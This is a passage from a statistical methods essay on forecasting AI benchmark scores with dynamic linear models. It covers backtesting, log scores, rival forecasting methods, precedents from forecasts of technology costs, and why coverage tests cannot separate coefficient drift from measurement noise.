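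The report should give drift's share as a range, with the values of V and W that produce each end. In the slope example, future drift accounts for 16% to 71% of the variance if W is between 0.25 and 4, and the forecast's standard deviation is between 5.0 and 9.5 points. Even a range this wide can help a funder decide whether to pay for more precise testing of the next model. Observation variance falls from 37% of the total at W = 0.25 to 10% at W = 4, so removing all of it would narrow the forecast band by about a fifth at most, whichever value of W in that range is right.

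## Testing the forecasts and the attribution

The reported range for drift's share is only as credible as the model behind it, so the analyst has to test the model on scores not used to fit it. A good fit to past data isn't enough, as the four diverging forecasts in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* show. The usual test is a backtest, in which the analyst repeats the forecast from several earlier dates, using only information available at the time, and compares each forecast with what happened.

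### Running the backtest

1. Pick a past date and remove every score and compute figure published after it.
2. Fit the model again from the start, including V, W and any weights on discount factors, and run the filter up to that date.
3. Forecast the next score, and the scores one, two, four and eight quarters ahead, each as a full probability distribution.
4. Compare the forecasts with the scores that arrived.
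5. Move the date forward by a quarter and repeat.

The first step is difficult because each refit of the ECI also revises old scores. A 2023 model's score in today's download depends partly on tests from 2026 and on an anchor, GPT-5, that didn't exist in 2024. An archived download avoids this problem, but without one, the analyst can refit the index using only the benchmark results available at the chosen date. Costa argues that a dated forecast is "a claim about a versioned measurement system". A backtest also needs a record of the version of every input.

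Hindsight can also enter through the analyst's own choices. A forecast dated June 2024 can't include extra variance for the arrival of reasoning models, because the first ones came out later. The analyst should also count the specifications tried. Saks (2026), who builds trading systems, reasonably argues in the self-published book *The Validation Crisis* that trying many versions and reporting the best one produces too narrow an interval.

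### Scoring the forecasts

Interval coverage is the simplest score. If the bands are right, about 80% of outcomes fall inside the 80% bands. But coverage doesn't measure how far outside a band an outcome lands, and a forecaster can raise it just by widening every band.

The log predictive score corrects for both. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which for a normal forecast with error e and variance Q is

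−½ ln(2πQ) − e²/(2Q)

A higher log score is better. On average, a forecaster who states half the true standard deviation loses 0.81 per forecast relative to one who states it correctly, and a forecaster who states double loses 0.32. In the slope example, the model that scored 157 against a forecast of 150 is outside the 80% band, which runs from 145.2 to 154.8. The log score is −3.99 with W = 1 and −4.09 with W = 0. The difference of 0.10 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 1.10 found earlier. One-step log scores add up over the record, so a small but consistent advantage eventually becomes visible.

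Standardised one-step errors, e/√Q, help diagnose faults in the model. If the model is correct, they are independent with mean zero and variance one. The seven-point miss is 1.87 forecast standard deviations, which is large but not extreme.

A run of errors with the same sign suggests that the filter is lagging, because W is too small or because the state equation lacks a growth rate. Human forecasters make the same mistake. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026, which looked too low within about a month even though it was above the 20 hours or less implied by the long-run trend. Short runs are weak evidence of lag, though, because in 20 independent forecasts a run of at least five errors of one sign happens 46% of the time by chance. Errors that keep switching sign suggest that the filter reacts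 too strongly to each score.

If the standardised errors grow over time, either the noise or the drift has increased. If models released close together scatter more widely around one another than earlier models did, the noise variance V has risen. If they all miss the forecast in the same direction, the relation has probably moved, or the evaluators have changed the scale. Errors that grow with compute instead of time suggest a wrong slope or a badly chosen origin.

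A single outlier can be a bad measurement, an unusual model or the beginning of a shift. The next few forecast errors usually show which it is, because they tend to change sign after a bad measurement but keep the same sign and shrink after a real step.

### With and without actual compute

A forecast for a given date can fail because the scaling relation changed or because the analyst misjudged future compute. The analyst can separate these causes by running the backtest twice, once with the compute that each later model actually used and once with a compute forecast based only on information available at the time.

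In the slope example, the forecast four steps ahead was 165 for a model with an expected x of 2. Suppose the model's compute turns out to be x = 1.7 and it scores 158. The dated forecast was seven points too high. With the actual compute, the forecast would have been 140 + 12.5 × 1.7 = 161.25, which is 3.25 points too high. The other 3.75 points came from the error in the compute forecast, so they aren't evidence for or against drift.

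The version with actual compute is the right one for testing the attribution, but it excludes the many frontier models without a compute figure. These missing figures are one reason *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release date as an input. The analyst should therefore compare the two versions on the same models. Otherwise, the version with actual compute will be tested mostly on open-weight models and the other mostly on frontier models.

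### The rivals

A dynamic linear model is more complicated than the methods forecasters already use, so it should predict better than each of them.

| Rival | How it forecasts | What beating it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Static regression | One line through all models so far | The coefficients have moved enough to matter |
| Random walk with drift | Latest score plus the average past change | Filtering out noise, or using compute, helps |
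| Rolling window | A line through the most recent models only | Gradual forgetting works better than a cut-off |
| Separate lines by model type | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Drift describes the change better than one known break |

Every rival model needs its own prediction bands and must be fitted to the same frozen data. The separate lines, for example, can't be fitted until several reasoning models have scores. Epoch AI's acceleration study, in which the separate lines did best on three of four measures, evaluated only the size of the errors, so it didn't test any bands.

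The random walk with drift forecasts from the latest score, including its noise. If the level drifts with variance W = 1, the observation noise has variance V = 9 and the growth rate is known, its one-step errors have a variance of 19, compared with 12.5 for the filter. Twenty steps ahead, the variances are 38 and 31.5. The gap is 6.5 in both cases, so the filter's advantage is proportionally much larger in short forecasts. A dynamic linear model that doesn't forecast better than the random walk one step ahead probably has too large a W or gains nothing from its compute term.

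A rolling window drops old data, which reduces bias after a relation changes but also makes the estimates less precise. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of linked series in which the link changed at a known date, and forecast one step ahead. In one experiment, with only ten observations after the break, adding five from before it made the forecasts worse. Adding 20 or more made them better than using none, because the gain in precision outweighed the bias. With 100 observations after the break, forecasts were best with just three from before it. The AI record after any recent change is closer to the ten-observation case, so the analyst should try several window lengths before concluding that the dynamic model beats a rolling window.

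### Two precedents from technology costs

The AI record is too short for a convincing test over many years. The closest tested precedents come from forecasts of what technologies cost.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used yearly unit costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, estimated each technology's average yearly change from its latest five changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts. If the yearly changes are independent, with variance σ², the expected squared error k years ahead is

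σ² × (k + k²/n)

where n is the number of changes used. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated growth rate. With n = 5, the second term makes up four-fifths of the total after 20 years. Having to estimate σ² from so few changes makes the bands wider still, by about 20% for an 80% band.

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the simple formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Bands based on the formula would therefore have had half the right variance, and with normal errors, a nominal 80% band that narrow covers only about 64% of outcomes. Farmer and Lafond traced the excess to correlation between successive changes, which was positive for 35 of the 45 technologies where they trusted the estimate. A version of the model with a strong enough correlation matched the errors at almost every horizon, but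 they chose its strength to fit those same errors. The much weaker correlation they got by averaging over individual technologies did not fit.

Observation noise makes successive changes negatively correlated, so a dynamic linear model with noise, a wandering level and a constant growth rate could not have reproduced the positive correlation seen here. A drifting growth rate could have produced it, but so could yearly averaging, because many of the costs are yearly averages and averaging a random walk makes its successive changes positively correlated.

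Another result from Farmer and Lafond supports steadier growth. Their forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 changes, roughly as expected if each technology had a constant growth rate. Heavy discounting of old data would have hurt these forecasts. However, Farmer and Lafond had dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in the middle of that record couldn't have known which ones to drop.

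The second precedent, the experience curve, is closer to a scaling relation because it has an input like compute. It relates the logarithm of a technology's cost to the logarithm of cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested such curves on 51 technologies, again with five-change windows and horizons of up to 20 years. They regressed yearly changes in cost on yearly changes in cumulative production and gave the model the true future production, which a forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, the model only slightly outperformed the random walk with drift, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

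Cumulative production grew so smoothly that it carried little more information than the date. In Lafond and colleagues' formula, a varying input reduces only the estimation part of the forecast variance, multiplying it by

r² / (r² + s²)

where r is the average yearly growth of the input, s is the standard deviation of that growth, and future growth matches the past average. If frontier compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is 0.91. Including compute would therefore shrink one part of the variance by only 9%. A tie between a compute-based model and a simple time trend would be no surprise and wouldn't show that compute is unimportant. Lafond and colleagues point out that the two methods should part ways when policy changes the growth of the input.

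Both studies got their precision by pooling dozens of technologies with separate histories. AI forecasters have data from only one industry, whose benchmarks and developers share many shocks.

### Tests on training curves

Machine-learning researchers have tested probabilistic forecasts of scaling curves on far more data, but for a different problem. Lee and colleagues ran their network on about 320 curves showing how performance changes with data, model size or training time. Its predictions were generally more accurate than those of fixed curves. Its stated confidence also matched the observed frequencies better than any rival's did on three of the four groups of curves where they measured calibration. Even so, the calibration scores imply typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points between confidence and frequency, although some of that may be noise from short curves. The network clearly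 failed on a curve that fell smoothly and then turned upward after the last observation, a kind of break they had left out of its training.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) directly reports coverage for a neural network trained on 144 language-model training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the language model's accuracy for the rest. Its nominal 80% bands covered 77.6% of outcomes, compared with 74.6% for a version that used only past accuracy and not the language model's predictions on individual words. The full network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the curve received the true future loss as an input.

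The coverage of these bands is close to the nominal level, and the tests included model families that the network hadn't trained on, one of them with a different architecture. On those families, the fixed curves' errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, which is evidence that a relation fitted to one recipe can fail on another. But within each run, the developer's recipe stays nearly the same from the first 20% to the end, whereas a forecast of the industry has to cover models built with methods that nobody has used yet. Coverage on training curves or new model families therefore can't show whether a band is wide enough for several years of drift across the industry.

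### Why good coverage doesn't validate the split

Even good coverage on industry data would not show how much of the variation comes from coefficient drift and how much from sampling noise, because different combinations of V and W can give the same one-step forecast variance. The table compares three versions of a model with a drifting level, after each filter has reached steady state.

| V | W | Drift's share, one step | Variance, 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 20 steps |
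|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 0.25 | 2% | 12.5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 9.0 | 1 | 8% | 12.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 32% | 12.5 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 88.5 |

All three rows have one-step bands of the same width. If the middle row is correct, the 80% bands from the other two still cover about 78% of outcomes, because using the wrong gain makes the errors only slightly larger. Distinguishing 78% from 80% by two standard errors would take about 1,600 independent forecasts. The correlation between successive errors is more informative. It would be about 0.19 for the top row and −0.22 for the bottom row, but with 20 errors its standard error is 0.22.

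Longer forecasts provide a sharper test, because drift accumulates and observation noise doesn't. For a drifting level, the expected squared error k steps ahead is

one-step squared error + (k − 1) × W

where W is the true drift variance. This holds even when the filter uses the wrong V and W, since every shock to the level after the forecast date adds to the error whatever the filter's settings. The rate at which squared errors grow with the horizon therefore estimates the true W, and the analyst can compare it with the W behind the reported attribution. Other sources of error grow at different rates.

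| Source of error | Growth of squared error with horizon k |
|---|---|
| Observation noise | None |
| Error in today's level | None |
| Drift in the level | In proportion to k |
| Error in today's growth rate | In proportion to k² |
| Error in a constant growth rate of compute | In proportion to k² |
| Drift in the growth rate | Towards k³ |

Using actual compute removes the fifth row. The analyst should also compare horizons at similar values of x, because errors in the slope grow with compute as well as time. Farmer and Lafond note that squared errors can grow faster than k² when the growth rate itself varies, though they saw no clear sign of this in technology costs. Such growth in AI data would favour a drifting growth rate over a drifting level, which is the choice that matters most for a five-year band.

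The test needs many forecasts. Fourteen quarterly scores, with the first six reserved for the initial fit, allow 36 forecasts across all horizons. Eight of these are one quarter ahead, and only one is eight quarters ahead. With V = 9 and W = 1, the average of the eight squared one-step errors has an expected value of 12.5 and a standard error of about 6. The single squared eight-step error has an expected value of 19.5 and a standard deviation of 28. With the scores available now, the test could detect only a very large error in W.

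### How little twenty forecasts can show

With 20 independent 80% intervals, the expected number of hits is 16, with a standard deviation of

√(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1.8

Out of 20 forecasts, a correct model scores between 13 and 19 hits 96% of the time. Bands with only half the correct variance, a shortfall as large as the one in technology costs, would score in that range 55% of the time, so 16 hits is weak evidence that the bands are right.

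Overlapping forecasts provide even less information. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters share three of the four quarters they cover, so one large shock can cause four consecutive misses. If 20 such forecasts provide as much information as five independent ones, the standard deviation of the coverage rate doubles from 9 to 18 percentage points. Models released on the same day share any shift in the relation, so counting them separately also overstates the evidence.

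Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial copies of their data from the model under test and ran the complete backtest on each. The spread of the results shows how much a statistic would vary if the model were true, including the effect of overlaps. An analyst of AI trends can do the same for each plausible pair of V and W, keeping the real release dates, compute figures and gaps. If the observed coverage and growth of errors are typical of the simulations under both W = 0.25 and W = 4, the backtest hasn't narrowed the attribution, and the published range should stay as wide as before.

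### A reporting checklist

- The version and download date of the scores and compute figures, and whether each backtest used archived or revised data.
- The state equation, the origin of the compute axis, the values or priors for V and W, and the number of specifications tried.
- Which forecasts used actual compute and which had to predict it.
- Coverage and average log score at each horizon, for the dynamic model and every rival, on the same models.
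- The number of forecasts at each horizon, and how many of them don't overlap.
- The standardised one-step errors in date order, with any interventions marked.
- The average squared error at each horizon, next to the values that the chosen V and W imply.
- Future drift and the total effect of drift, each as a range, with the V and W behind both ends.
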